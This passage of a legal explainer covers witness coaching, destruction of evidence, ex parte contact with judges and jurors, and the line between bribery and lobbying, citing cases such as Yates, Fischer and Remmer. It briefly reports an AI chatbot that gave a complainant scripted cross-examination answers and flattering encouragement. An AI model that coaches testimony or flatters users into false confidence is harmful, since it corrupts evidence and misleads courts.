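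The suggestions in these experiments were false, and nobody rehearsed true answers with a lawyer. The results are therefore more direct evidence for banning the suggestion of facts than for banning rehearsal. Still, lawyers often do not know which details are true. Maria's lawyer might rely on another witness and tell her in good faith that the forklift's lights were off, when they were on. The gap between the two chatbots also suggests that approval matters, so a lawyer who says "good, that's very helpful" after a mistaken answer may be reinforcing the mistake.

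### The complainant who prepared with AI

*R v FGD* concerned a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness. During cross-examination, the defence challenged the complainant's account of where they had been at a particular time that evening. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and brought back screenshots to support this account. The defence asked for a full download of the complainant's phone, and the judge ordered one.

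The download included two documents with a summary of the complainant's account and 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The complainant explained that they had used AI to prepare for court. The text included a promise to show them "how strong and consistent your account actually is", similar to the encouragement from Chan and colleagues' chatbot.

The trial judge decided that this was coaching and that a fair trial had become impossible, so he stayed (halted) the proceedings. The defence had argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from what came from the documents.

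The Court of Appeal reversed the stay in June 2026 and ordered a retrial. The prosecution had not disputed that the documents were a forbidden form of coaching, so the appeal was about the remedy. A stay is a last resort, and the trial judge had not explained why lesser measures would fail. The complainant's main evidence was a police interview recorded shortly after the first complaint, apparently years before the complainant used AI, so only the answers in cross-examination were in doubt. The documents also showed exactly what the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually leaves no full record. The jury could read the documents, and the judge could give a firm warning.

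Some evidence casts doubt on how much a warning achieves. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 mock jurors a filmed murder trial with either weak or strong identification evidence. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with a longer one explaining how memory can fail. But the longer instruction did not make jurors better at telling weak evidence from strong. The jurors in the retrial would have more information, because they could compare the complainant's answers with the suggested ones.

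The court nevertheless said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding their evidence. It also warned complainants in sexual cases that using AI could expose more of their private lives to investigation.

### Weighing the two approaches

The American rule depends mainly on truth and intent, so it works best against lawyers who know they are helping someone to lie, and less well when everyone is honest. If Maria's lawyer mentions that the forklift's lights were off, and she then comes to remember them that way, nobody has lied. The usual American remedy for coaching is cross-examination, which the Supreme Court recommended in *Geders v. United States* (1976). But cross-examination is better at exposing a liar than a witness who sincerely believes a false memory.

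A court can apply the English rule by comparing the training material with the facts of the case, without proof of what the lawyer intended or whether the testimony was false. But a truthful witness who expresses herself badly gets less help under this rule, and a jury may disbelieve her for that reason. An American lawyer could fairly say that suggesting clearer words to Maria helps the jury understand what she saw, though the same help would make a mistaken witness more convincing.

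The English rule therefore seems better when a case depends on someone's memory of a brief event, such as an accident or an assault. The American rule is easier to defend when the witness is an accountant explaining a set of ledgers, because the other side can check the explanation against the documents. Lawyers can also avoid some of the risk under either rule. If Maria's lawyer records her account before showing her the safety log or telling her what anyone else saw, there is something to compare her later testimony with, as there was in *FGD*.

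## What does the law do when evidence is destroyed or altered?

An early record can show that a witness's story has changed, but only if nobody destroys or rewrites the record first. In the United States, anyone who does this may be prosecuted. In a civil case, the judge may also let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the side that got rid of it, which is called an adverse inference. *Spoliation* is the legal term for the destruction, alteration or loss of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve.

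### Crimes against records

Before 2002, federal prosecutors had more trouble charging people who shredded documents themselves than people who told others to do it. Courts had read the general obstruction statute to cover only conduct closely tied to a pending judicial proceeding. The law firm Proskauer notes that prosecutors had to treat Arthur Andersen's shredding as witness tampering. Congress filled the gap with two offences in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in response to Enron's fraud.

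Section 1519 of Title 18 carries up to 20 years in prison. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, the prosecution must prove that the defendant knowingly destroyed, hid, changed or faked a document, a record or a tangible object, intending to obstruct or influence a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The matter need not have begun, because the section also covers acts in "contemplation" of one. The section does not use the troublesome word "corruptly".

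Section 1512(c)(1) makes it a crime to corruptly alter, destroy, mutilate or conceal a document or other object in order to impair its integrity or availability for use in an official proceeding.

Suppose a cheese maker expects a visit from a federal food inspector and rewrites the log of refrigerator temperatures. Section 1519 covers this even if the inspector notices the change. Section 1512(c) may not cover it, because several courts have held that an official proceeding must be more formal than an investigation.

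### The undersized fish

An officer boarded John Yates's fishing boat off Florida and found red grouper that looked shorter than the legal minimum of 20 inches. According to The New York Times, the officer put 72 of them in a crate and told Yates, the captain, to take it to port. Yates had the fish thrown overboard and replaced with larger ones, but a second inspection raised suspicion and a crew member admitted the swap. A jury convicted Yates under section 1519, on the theory that a fish is a "tangible object", and the judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail.

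The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. According to Willamette Law Online's *Yates v. United States* (2015), a tangible object in section 1519 must be capable of recording or preserving information. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for four justices, who relied on the statute's context and its origin in a financial scandal. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought the section's nouns, verbs and title all suggested something like a file, partly because the verbs include making a false entry, which is hard to do in a fish. Justice Kagan, writing for the dissenters, thought a fish was plainly a tangible object.

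Kagan also argued that a captain who dumps undersized fish is no less blameworthy than one who shreds the log of his catch. That seems right, and the fish were better evidence of their length than a log would have been. The main argument for the narrower reading is that Kagan's is too severe, because it would extend a 20-year felony to the disposal of any object in almost any federal matter. Yates still had a separate conviction, which he had not contested, for disposing of property to prevent its seizure.

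### Corrupting the evidence or blocking the door

The other half of section 1512(c), as worded, is broader. It covers anyone who corruptly "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes any official proceeding". Prosecutors used it against many people who entered the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Congress was meeting to certify the presidential election. They alleged that one defendant, Joseph Fischer, had urged rioters to "charge" and had pushed police officers.

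The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that prosecutors must prove more than obstruction of the session. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that they must show the defendant impaired, or tried to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that section 1512(c)(1) lists particular ways of spoiling evidence, so the catch-all that follows in section 1512(c)(2) covers other ways of doing the same thing. If it covered every kind of obstruction, the list would be pointless, and activists and lobbyists could face decades in prison. The catch-all still covers creating false evidence and interfering with testimony or intangible information, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Limits Scope Of Sarbanes-Oxley's Prohibition On Obstructing Official Proceedings* (2024).

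Suppose a federal judge is deciding whether a bridge is safe. An engineer swaps the real stress readings for forged ones, and a protester chains the courtroom doors shut. Both interfere with the proceeding, but only the engineer violates section 1512(c)(2) as the Court reads it. The protester causes a delay that everyone can see and leaves the evidence unchanged. The forged readings may lead the judge to a decision that looks sound and that drivers then rely on.

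This is a good reason to treat corrupted evidence as a distinct wrong, though not necessarily a worse one. Assaulting a police officer is a serious crime under other statutes, and Fischer faced charges under them. The distinction doesn't depend on secrecy, because burning the readings in front of the judge would still impair their availability. Section 1512(c)(2) protects the evidence available to the decision-maker. A bribe to the judge would leave that evidence intact, so a separate law is needed to protect the judge's decision from bribery.

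One act can fall on both sides of this line. A rioter who storms the chamber to seize the certificates of electoral votes attacks both the meeting and its documents. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who agreed with the majority, noted that the lower courts could still consider whether Fischer had tried to impair anything used in the session.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that "otherwise" means "by other means". She thought "corruptly" would protect innocent activists and lobbyists, although she acknowledged that its meaning was unsettled. The majority instead narrowed the conduct the law forbids. That gives lobbyists firmer protection, because courts can usually identify interference with evidence more easily than a corrupt purpose.

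### When the duty to preserve begins

People and companies may normally throw their papers away. In civil cases, they must preserve evidence once litigation is pending or reasonably foreseeable, which can be well before anyone files a suit.

In *SA&H Alabama Holdings, LLC v. Last Minute Investments B Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware had to decide when litigation became reasonably foreseeable. Jason Gerstman had sold his heating and cooling businesses. In October 2023 the buyers sent demand letters to two of his former employees, who had left for a competitor. Gerstman was surprised not to get one himself, and wrote in a text message that he "wouldn't put it past them to try" to hold back money they owed him. In early 2024 he deleted messages he had exchanged with one of the former employees. He pointed out that he was not yet in litigation with the buyers,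 but the judge held that he could reasonably foresee it from October 2023.

In 2025, Gerstman's lawyers, whom he had apparently misled, assured the buyers that he had produced complete message threads. The buyers noticed that some messages he had supposedly "liked" were missing from the threads. He then admitted deleting messages, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith. The judge did not make the same finding about gaps in his call records, because the buyers had not shown that he suppressed those records.

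### From a stolen jewel to Rule 37(e)

The adverse inference goes back at least to *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case of 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones on the pretext of weighing it. The boy refused an offer of three halfpence and got back an empty setting. He sued but could not prove what the stones were worth. The chief justice told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should presume the strongest against him and value the stones as the finest that would fit the setting.

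In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now governs lost electronic evidence. e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints the 2015 version with the drafting committee's notes. A judge works through it in this order:

1. The party must have lost electronic information that it had a duty to preserve. The rule does not cover paper or physical objects.
2. The loss must result from the party's failure to take reasonable steps. The committee did not expect perfection, and it told judges to consider the party's resources and experience. A company that stored its files sensibly is not at fault if a flood destroys them.
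3. The information must be impossible to restore or replace through additional discovery, the process by which the parties obtain evidence from each other and from outsiders.
4. If the loss prejudices the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". These can include letting the jury hear about the loss or barring a particular piece of evidence.
5. If the party acted with "intent to deprive" the other side of the information, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable, tell the jury that they may or must presume so, or end the case against that party.

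Step five does not require step four. The committee reasoned that destroying evidence to keep it from an opponent suggests both that it was unfavourable to the destroyer and that the opponent suffered from losing it. A court cannot easily apply an effect test to evidence nobody can read, so it uses the destroyer's intent as a clue to the effect.

### Why carelessness is no longer enough

In *Residential Funding Corp. v. DeGeorge Financial Corp.* (2002), the Second Circuit had allowed an adverse inference even when a party lost evidence through negligence alone. The argument for this standard is that the loss hurts the opposing party just as much whether it was negligent or deliberate, so the party that lost the evidence should bear the risk that it was damaging.

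The committee rejected this for electronic information. People destroy evidence on purpose because they fear what is in it, but they lose helpful and harmful files alike through carelessness. Telling jurors to assume the worst about a carelessly lost file might therefore "tip the balance" when the file itself would not have. The committee also worried that companies were spending too much on preserving data because they feared severe sanctions.

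The Second Circuit confirmed the change in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Richard Hoffer claimed that police in Yonkers, New York, used excessive force when they arrested him. Officer Trevor Goff testified that he used his taser on Hoffer twice and that each use generates a video, but that the first "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer's girlfriend testified that she saw another officer at the station with a USB drive and heard that officer tell Goff that it showed "everything that we did and nothing that he did".

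The trial judge refused to give an adverse inference instruction. He saw no clear evidence that the first video had ever existed, and the officers had not tried to hide the two taser uses. Hoffer's lawyer could still mention the missing video in closing. The jury found for the officers, and the Second Circuit upheld the result.

The Second Circuit held that neither negligence nor knowledge satisfies "intent to deprive", so the rule requires something close to purpose, the highest of the four mental states. But a preponderance of the evidence is enough to prove that intent. Some trial judges had required clear and convincing evidence, which the court thought would make an already demanding standard too hard to meet.

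*Residential Funding* still applies to non-electronic evidence in the Second Circuit. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), a guide in the journal *Judicature*, uses *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp.* (2001) to illustrate how much the type of evidence can matter. The plaintiff sued over a car that was no longer available for the manufacturer to test. The Fourth Circuit approved dismissal, even though the loss may have been only negligent, because the manufacturer could not defend itself without the car.

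### Three ways to lose a message

Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail on March 1, injuring the driver, Dana. Leo, the depot manager, has been exchanging messages with a mechanic about the brakes, on a phone that deletes every message after 30 days. On March 10 Dana's lawyer writes to say that Dana will sue the company in federal court.

On February 9, before the crash, Leo's phone automatically deleted a message from January 10. Assuming nobody had reason to expect a lawsuit then, the company had no duty to preserve the message, and Dana gets no remedy under Rule 37(e).

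A message of February 20 is still on the phone when the letter arrives. Leo means to turn off automatic deletion but forgets, and the message disappears on March 22. He has failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. In a similar 2024 case described by the law firm Sidley, a federal judge in Ohio found an "experienced businessman" negligent for not discovering and disabling automatic deletion on his phone. If Dana can get the message from the mechanic, the judge takes no action over the loss. If she cannot, and the loss harms her case, the judge can let her tell the jury what happened but may not tell the jurors to assume that the message was damaging.

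EDRM's *Rule 37(e)(1) Sanctions for Breach of Duty to Preserve Communications* (2025) describes a case that fell into this middle category. The plaintiff could not remember the passwords for her phone or her online account, and her telephone company no longer had a log of the messages. The defendants wanted the case dismissed, but the evidence of her intent was "mixed", so a magistrate judge recommended letting the defendants tell the jury that she had failed to preserve the messages.

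Suppose Leo reads the letter and deletes his whole conversation with the mechanic that evening, but keeps everything else. He may never admit why, but according to Sidley, the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that judges can infer intent from when someone deleted evidence, the steps they took to delete it, and what they chose to keep. All three count against Leo. The judge could instruct the jury to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company or, in an extreme case, enter judgment for Dana without a trial. Prosecutors could also charge Leo under section 1512(c)(1), because a federal lawsuit is an official proceeding and he knew one was coming.

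Yet if the mechanic kept a full copy, Rule 37(e) provides no sanction even for Leo's deliberate deletion, because the information isn't lost. The judge would have to rely on other powers, such as the power to punish false answers in discovery.

### Taking away the gain

The adverse inference is useful because a court can draw it without knowing what the evidence contained. The goldsmith in *Armory* gained nothing by hiding the stones, because he had to pay as if they were the finest. If the real stones were poor, he could save money by producing them.

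The inference deters destruction less well when the destroyer might never be caught. Suppose an email would cost a company $1 million at trial, and the company has an even chance of deleting it unnoticed. If the inference would also cost the company $1 million when it is caught, deletion reduces its expected loss to $500,000. To remove the incentive, the court would have to make the company at least $2 million worse off when it is caught. This is an argument for presuming the worst, as in *Armory*, and for adding costs or criminal penalties in deliberate cases. Jurors may also decline to draw an inference that the judge permits but does not require.

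The objection about innocent loss is convincing when someone has forgotten a setting. But an intent requirement also benefits people who deliberately lose evidence without leaving signs of their intent, and the person asking for the inference usually knows the least about how the evidence was lost. Hoffer, for example, could not find out what had happened to the taser video, if there was one.

Delaware's state courts have a rule that leaves less room for this. According to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026), their version of Rule 37(e) lets judges presume that lost information was unfavourable if the party that lost it was reckless. In May 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this standard in a lawsuit over the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment. After being told to preserve evidence, the controlling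 stockholder and senior officers had set some of their chats on the messaging app Signal to delete messages within hours or less. The court found that they were at least reckless and therefore presumed certain facts.

Recklessness seems the better standard for a party that knows about a lawsuit and controls the deletion settings. Leo would be reckless if he remembered the setting, realised what it might erase and left it on, but not if he forgot about his phone.

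## Why is private contact with judges and jurors forbidden?

A party can influence a case improperly without destroying or falsifying anything. Suppose Priya is suing a builder, Tom, over a cracked foundation. While the judge is considering the ruling, Priya's lawyer finds an engineering table suggesting that Tom's concrete was too thin, and emails it to the judge without copying Tom's lawyer. The table is accurate and relevant, and Priya's lawyer could have asked to present it in open court. The email still breaks the rules because it is an *ex parte* contact. This is a communication with a judge or other adjudicator about a case that leaves out the other side.

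### Rules for lawyers, judges and outsiders

Lawyers must follow their state's version of Model Rule 3.5. One clause of the Missouri Supreme Court's *Impartiality and Decorum of the Tribunal* (1985) forbids lawyers to influence judges or jurors by illegal means, such as bribes. A separate clause forbids any ex parte communication with them during the proceeding, unless a law or court order allows it. This second clause therefore applies even when the lawyer's methods are otherwise innocent. Under the American Bar Association's *Comment on Rule 3.5*, a lawyer may generally talk to willing jurors after the judge has discharged them, when they can no longer decide the case.

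Judges have a matching duty. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015), a judge may not "initiate, permit, or consider" ex parte communications, with exceptions for matters such as scheduling. Priya's lawyer may ring to ask what time the hearing starts, but not to discuss the concrete. A judge who receives a forbidden message should tell the parties what it contained and let them respond. *Judicial Ex Parte Communication Laws and Policies* (2017) describes how the public flooded Fourth Circuit judges with emails about a pending case over a presidential executive order, and the clerk notified all the parties.

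Two federal statutes apply to outsiders as well as lawyers. Section 1503 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code forbids trying to influence a juror or court officer "corruptly, or by threats or force", and usually carries up to ten years in prison. Section 1504 forbids trying to influence a juror's decision by writing to the juror about it, and carries at most six months. It requires no threat, lie or corrupt purpose. A neighbour who mails a juror an accurate news clipping about the defendant, hoping to affect the verdict, would violate it.

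Congress applied similar rules to federal agencies that decide matters after a formal hearing, for example when two companies compete for one licence. Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* bars interested outsiders and the officials involved in the decision from contacting each other privately about the merits. The ban starts no later than the notice of the hearing, and earlier for anyone who knows the notice is coming.

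An official who takes part in a forbidden contact must place the letter, or a memorandum of the conversation, on the public record, together with any replies. Disclosure repairs much of the harm, because the rival company can read the letter and answer it. But a company that risked only disclosure would have little reason not to attempt private contact. If a party knowingly made the contact, the agency may therefore also require it to show why it should not lose its claim as a result.

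### What the other side would have said

An accurate message can mislead a judge when the person best placed to explain its limits never sees it. Tom's lawyer might have pointed out that the engineering table applies to clay soil, while Priya's house stands on sand. Nothing in the table is false, and Priya's lawyer may not have known about the soil. The judge, who is not an engineer, could easily have missed the problem too.

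The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.5 Impartiality and Decorum of the Tribunal* gives this loss of the right to respond as one reason for the ban. It also warns that ex parte contacts suggest bias and give the appearance of favouritism. Tom's suspicion would be reasonable if the judge and Priya had a private lunch, because nobody else could tell whether they talked about the weather, the concrete or money. That makes this second reason stronger than a concern for appearances alone, which a court could protect by keeping the contact secret. A ban on discussing the case in private at least gives everyone a clear rule.

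A closed record also lets an appeals court check the decision, because that court reviews the evidence and arguments the parties presented. If the trial judge relied on the emailed table without mentioning it, Tom's lawyer would not know to challenge it, and the appeals court would not know to review it.

### When an outsider reaches a juror

Disclosure works less well with jurors because it cannot make them forget a remark. In *Remmer v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1954, somebody told a juror in a tax evasion trial that he could profit by returning a verdict for the defendant. The juror reported this to the judge, who told the prosecutors but not the defence. After an FBI investigation, the judge and prosecutors apparently concluded that the remark was a joke. The juror became foreman, and the jury convicted Remmer, who learned of the incident from the newspapers.

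The Supreme Court held that private contact with a juror about the case during a criminal trial is "presumptively prejudicial", unless it follows the court's known rules and instructions and the parties know about it. At a hearing the defendant can take part in, the government then has a heavy burden to show that the contact was harmless. The Court also criticised having an FBI agent question a juror during the trial, because the questions could unsettle the juror. It said the trial judge should not have decided the matter after hearing from only one side.

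*Remmer* uses an effect test but reverses the usual burden of proof. The burden matters a great deal because whichever side bears it is likely to struggle. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, jurors may testify that an outsider approached them, but generally not about how the approach affected their votes. On remand, the trial judge found no harm, but the Supreme Court disagreed in a second *Remmer* decision in 1956 and ordered a new trial.

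Private contact with jurors can require a new trial even if the outsider did not mean to influence anyone. In *Gold v. United States* (1957), an FBI agent working on a different case had contacted jurors or their families. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial, reasoning that an unintentional intrusion still has an effect.

Later decisions weakened the presumption. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), a juror in a murder trial had applied for a job with the district attorney's office, and the prosecutors who knew did not disclose it until after the verdict. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require a new trial every time a juror is in a potentially compromising situation. It said the remedy is a hearing where the defendant can try to prove actual bias, which seems to put the burden of proof back on the defendant. In *United States v. Olano* (1993), two alternate jurors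 sat in on the jury's deliberations, and the defence did not object. The Court refused to reverse the convictions and said the ultimate question is whether an intrusion affected the deliberations and thereby the verdict.

The Court did not overrule *Remmer* in either case, and appeals courts disagree about how much of it is still binding. The Ninth Circuit's *Gregory Dean Caliendo v. Warden of California Men's Colony* (2004) still applied a presumption of prejudice after a detective who was a crucial prosecution witness talked at length with several jurors. Other courts expect the defendant to show first that the contact was likely to cause harm.

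By its wording, *Remmer* also applies only to contact about the case. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* concerns a prosecutor who emailed a juror about a private accounting matter. The prosecutor worked in the office trying the defendant, Christopher Blauvelt, but had no part in that trial. The email looks bad, but it gave the juror nothing to weigh against Blauvelt.

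Courts can also punish a contact without undoing the verdict. In the death penalty case described in the Department of Justice's *Basham v. United States*, the jury forewoman called several news outlets during the trial, in defiance of the judge's orders. The judge held her in contempt, but he found that no juror had received any substantive information about the case from the media, and he refused to order a new sentencing hearing. The calls were enough for contempt regardless of their effect. A new hearing would have required a second jury to decide whether Basham should die, so it makes sense that the judge wanted some sign of harm before ordering one.

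### Leaflets on the courthouse steps

Jury nullification occurs when jurors acquit a defendant even though the evidence shows that he broke the law. Jurors can do this because nobody may punish them for their verdict or retry a person they have acquitted, but judges usually decline to tell them that they can. The Fully Informed Jury Association publishes pamphlets to inform jurors of this power.

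Julian Heicklen, a retired chemistry professor, handed out such pamphlets outside the federal courthouse in Manhattan, and prosecutors charged him under section 1504. Their reading of the statute was reasonable, since it covers attempts to influence jurors on matters "pertaining to" their duties. But in *United States v. Heicklen* (2012), Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the charge. She held that the writing must relate to a specific case before the juror or to a point in dispute between the parties in that case, and Heicklen's pamphlets related to neither.

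The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Iannicelli* (2019) reached a similar result under a state statute. Mark Iannicelli and Eric Brandt stood in the plaza beside a Denver courthouse, asked people whether they were there for jury duty, and gave brochures to those who said yes. The statute covers anyone who tries to communicate with a juror outside the trial proceedings, intending to influence the juror's decision "in a case". The court held that people waiting for jury selection count as jurors, but that the defendant must intend to influence a decision in a "specifically identifiable case". Iannicelli and Brandt never asked anyone which trial they were there for.

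The majority argued, partly from grammar, that the statute must refer to one particular case, because it mentions "a case" and then "the case". The majority also thought the prosecution's broader reading would threaten freedom of speech. It could make criminals of people who protest against the death penalty outside a courthouse during a capital trial, or who write a newspaper article urging jurors to acquit when they think the state has gone too far.

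A speaker can target a case without naming it. The Colorado Supreme Court compared Iannicelli's conduct with that of Turney, an Alaskan whose friend Hall was on trial for a weapons offence. Turney approached jurors in the trial and urged them to call the same association's telephone number to learn their rights. One juror called, changed his vote from guilty to not guilty and told the others why. Another juror also switched, and the jury could not reach a verdict. In *Turney v. State* (1997), the Alaska Supreme Court rejected Turney's argument that the state's jury tampering statute was too broad.

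Turney and Iannicelli promoted much the same information, and both did so outside the trial proceedings, so a channel test alone would treat them alike. They differ because Turney was trying to change the outcome of Hall's trial, so these statutes combine a channel test with an intent test.

Two Colorado justices dissented. Justice Carlos Samour argued that people who influence jurors outside the courtroom undermine public confidence in verdicts, whether or not they have a particular trial in mind. The brochures give his argument some support. One advised readers to say during jury selection that they "don't keep track of political issues", so that the judge and prosecutors would not remove them. This advice encourages jurors to mislead the court and could affect many trials.

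Still, the majority's line is easier to defend. Iannicelli and Brandt worked in public, so prosecutors could read the brochures, ask prospective jurors about them and request an instruction from the judge. Hall's prosecutors had no such chance to respond to what Turney told a juror during the trial. The majority added that its reading would not necessarily let someone enter a jury assembly room and lecture the people waiting there, because the state can restrict access to its buildings by other means.

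### Why regulators may hold private meetings

Officials who write general rules face much looser restrictions. In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. After the public comment period closed, EPA officials kept meeting with coal companies, environmental groups, White House staff and Senator Robert Byrd, who was worried about the effect on coal reserves. The Environmental Defense Fund challenged the limits partly because of these contacts.

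In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit accepted that an agency deciding between "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege" should keep its decision-makers away from ex parte contacts. But the judges thought this made less sense for rules that set general policy. Unelected officials write these rules, so the rules' legitimacy depends partly on the officials being open to the people who must live under them. The officials also need information from industry and other groups. The judges warned against treating all lobbying as improper merely because it would be improper in a courtroom.

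The Clean Air Act required the EPA to keep a public file, called a docket, and forbade it to base the rule on information outside that file. If the agency wanted to rely on a coal company's new data on reserves, it would therefore have to put the data in the docket. The agency had not recorded an April 30 meeting with the President. The judges did not require it to, because it was not using any information from that meeting to defend the rule.

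This protection is weaker than a closed record in court. The same docket might support a strict or a lenient limit, and a private conversation with the President might decide which the agency chooses. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this and accepted it, reasoning that Congress had not meant rulemaking to be a technocratic process free of politics. That is a good reason to let a President influence national energy policy, but not to let him influence which of two companies wins a licence. The judges noted that conversations about such individual decisions might have to go on the record.

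Some pressure is improper even in rulemaking. The judges discussed an earlier case where a congressman threatened to withhold money for Washington's subway unless the Secretary of Transportation approved a bridge. A decision based on that threat would be invalid, because Congress had not made subway funding a relevant factor in approving bridges. Senator Byrd, by contrast, had argued about the effects of the sulphur limits. When the law lets everyone use a channel, it has to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence by what people say there.

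### Keeping out the truth

One objection to a channel rule is that it makes judges and jurors ignore true and useful information. If the engineering table did apply to Priya's soil, the judge would decide the case better after reading it.

The rule is usually a small burden, because Priya's lawyer can send Tom's lawyer a copy and ask the judge to consider the table openly. If the judge has already read the email, she can tell Tom's lawyer about it and invite a reply, then use the information without giving Priya an unfair advantage. The same remedy suits a tenant without a lawyer who writes to the judge because he doesn't know the procedure, since punishing him would not improve the decision.

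The objection is more serious when there is no open way to get the information to the jury. A judge may exclude reliable evidence because the police obtained it illegally, or because it would prejudice the jury more than inform them. A stranger who mails that evidence to a juror may be telling the truth, but is also overriding a decision that the judge made after hearing both sides and that an appeals court can review. If strangers could do this freely, the rules of evidence would not protect the parties.

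Nullification is the hardest case, because jurors do have the power to acquit and the judge will probably not mention it. Under the leaflet decisions, Iannicelli may tell anyone in Denver about this power, but Turney may not tell the jurors in his friend Hall's trial, who have the most immediate use for it. The best defence of this result is that Turney chose those jurors because he wanted Hall to go free. If jurors should know about nullification, it would be fairer for judges to tell every jury than for defendants' friends to tell some of them.

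## What separates a bribe from lobbying?

Most officials are easier to approach than judges. A builder, for example, may call a city council member to ask for a vote. Because this kind of contact is allowed, US law separates bribery from lobbying mainly by whether somebody offered or took something of value in exchange for an official act. Lawyers call this exchange a *quid pro quo*, Latin for "something for something".

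The exchange is easy to recognise when a contractor hands over cash for a contract, but harder when a donor supports a candidate who already shares the donor's views, or when a grateful resident sends a gift after a vote.

### Bribes and gratuities

A gratuity is a reward or token of thanks for an official act. Section 201 of Title 18 forbids federal officials to take bribes and, in a separate subsection, most gratuities. Section 666 applies to people who work for state, local and tribal governments, and for other organisations that receive more than $10,000 a year in federal aid. The main provisions, as reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024), compare as follows.

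| | Federal bribes, 201(b) | Federal gratuities, 201(c) | State and local officials, 666 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between payment and act | The giver intends to influence an official act, or the official takes the payment in return for being influenced | The payment is "for or because of" an official act | The giver intends to influence or reward the official, or the official intends to be influenced or rewarded, in connection with business worth $5,000 or more |
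| "Corruptly" required? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 2 years | 10 years |

All three provisions apply to givers as well as officials.

A gratuity is illegal only if it is linked to a particular official act. A trade association of fruit and nut growers gave Mike Espy, the Secretary of Agriculture, tennis tickets, luggage, meals and other gifts worth about $5,900. The prosecutor argued that the growers' business before Espy's department was enough to make the gifts illegal. In *United States v. Sun-Diamond Growers* (1999), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the prosecution must connect the gift to a specific official act. Otherwise a championship team could commit a crime by giving the President a jersey, because some matter affecting the team is nearly always before the President.

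A bribe, unlike a gratuity, requires an intent to give or receive something in exchange for an official act. A gratuity may reward an act the official has already performed or already decided to perform, so a gift that arrives before the act can still be only a gratuity.

### Campaign contributions

Candidates have to ask for money, and they often ask people who stand to gain from their policies. Robert McCormick, a West Virginia legislator, supported a bill to help foreign-trained doctors. He told their lobbyist that his campaign was expensive and that he had heard nothing from the doctors. He then received cash. Prosecutors charged him with extortion "under color of official right", an offence that covers officials who, because of their office, obtain payments they are not owed.

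The Supreme Court reversed the defendant's conviction in *McCormick v. United States* (1991). It reasoned that legislators can hardly avoid helping their supporters and asking them for money as long as private donors pay for campaigns. According to *The White Collar Appeal*, a commentary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, prosecutors in such a case must therefore prove that the official made an "explicit promise or undertaking" to perform or not perform an official act.

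A year later, *Evans v. United States* (1992) seemed to require less. An undercover FBI agent, posing as a developer who wanted land rezoned, gave a Georgia county commissioner $7,000 in cash and a $1,000 campaign cheque. The Court held that prosecutors need only show that an official obtained a payment he was not entitled to, knowing that it was in return for official acts. The official need not have demanded the payment or kept his side of the bargain. Justice Anthony Kennedy added that the two sides need not put the exchange into words, because otherwise officials could evade the law with winks and nods.

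Courts still disagree about how to combine "explicit" with "knowing". Judge Nalbandian observed in *United States v. Alexander Sittenfeld aka P.G. Sittenfeld* that politicians often ask for donations and make promises at the same place and time. Sittenfeld, a Cincinnati councilman, had agreed to accept $20,000 for his political action committee from undercover agents. The President later pardoned him, and the Supreme Court allowed the case to be dismissed without deciding whether the evidence of an exchange had to be unambiguous.

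Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, is serving 20 years for a conspiracy involving $60 million from the energy company FirstEnergy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Householder v. United States*, he asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a candidate enters a quid pro quo by accepting a contribution while knowing that the donor believes it will bring official action. The Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Justices Won't Review Ex-Ohio House Speaker's RICO Case*, 2026).

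Knowledge of the donor's belief seems too weak a test. A teachers' union may give money to a candidate who has promised to raise school spending and believe that its support will help bring about the increase. The candidate knows this, but would have supported the increase without the money. The case is different if she tells the union that her vote depends on the donation.

### What the official has to sell

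Prosecutors have also used a fraud statute that protects the public's right to an official's "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited that vague phrase to bribes and kickbacks, so hiding a conflict of interest was no longer enough. Prosecutors therefore had to prove bribery to convict Robert McDonnell, the governor of Virginia, under this statute.

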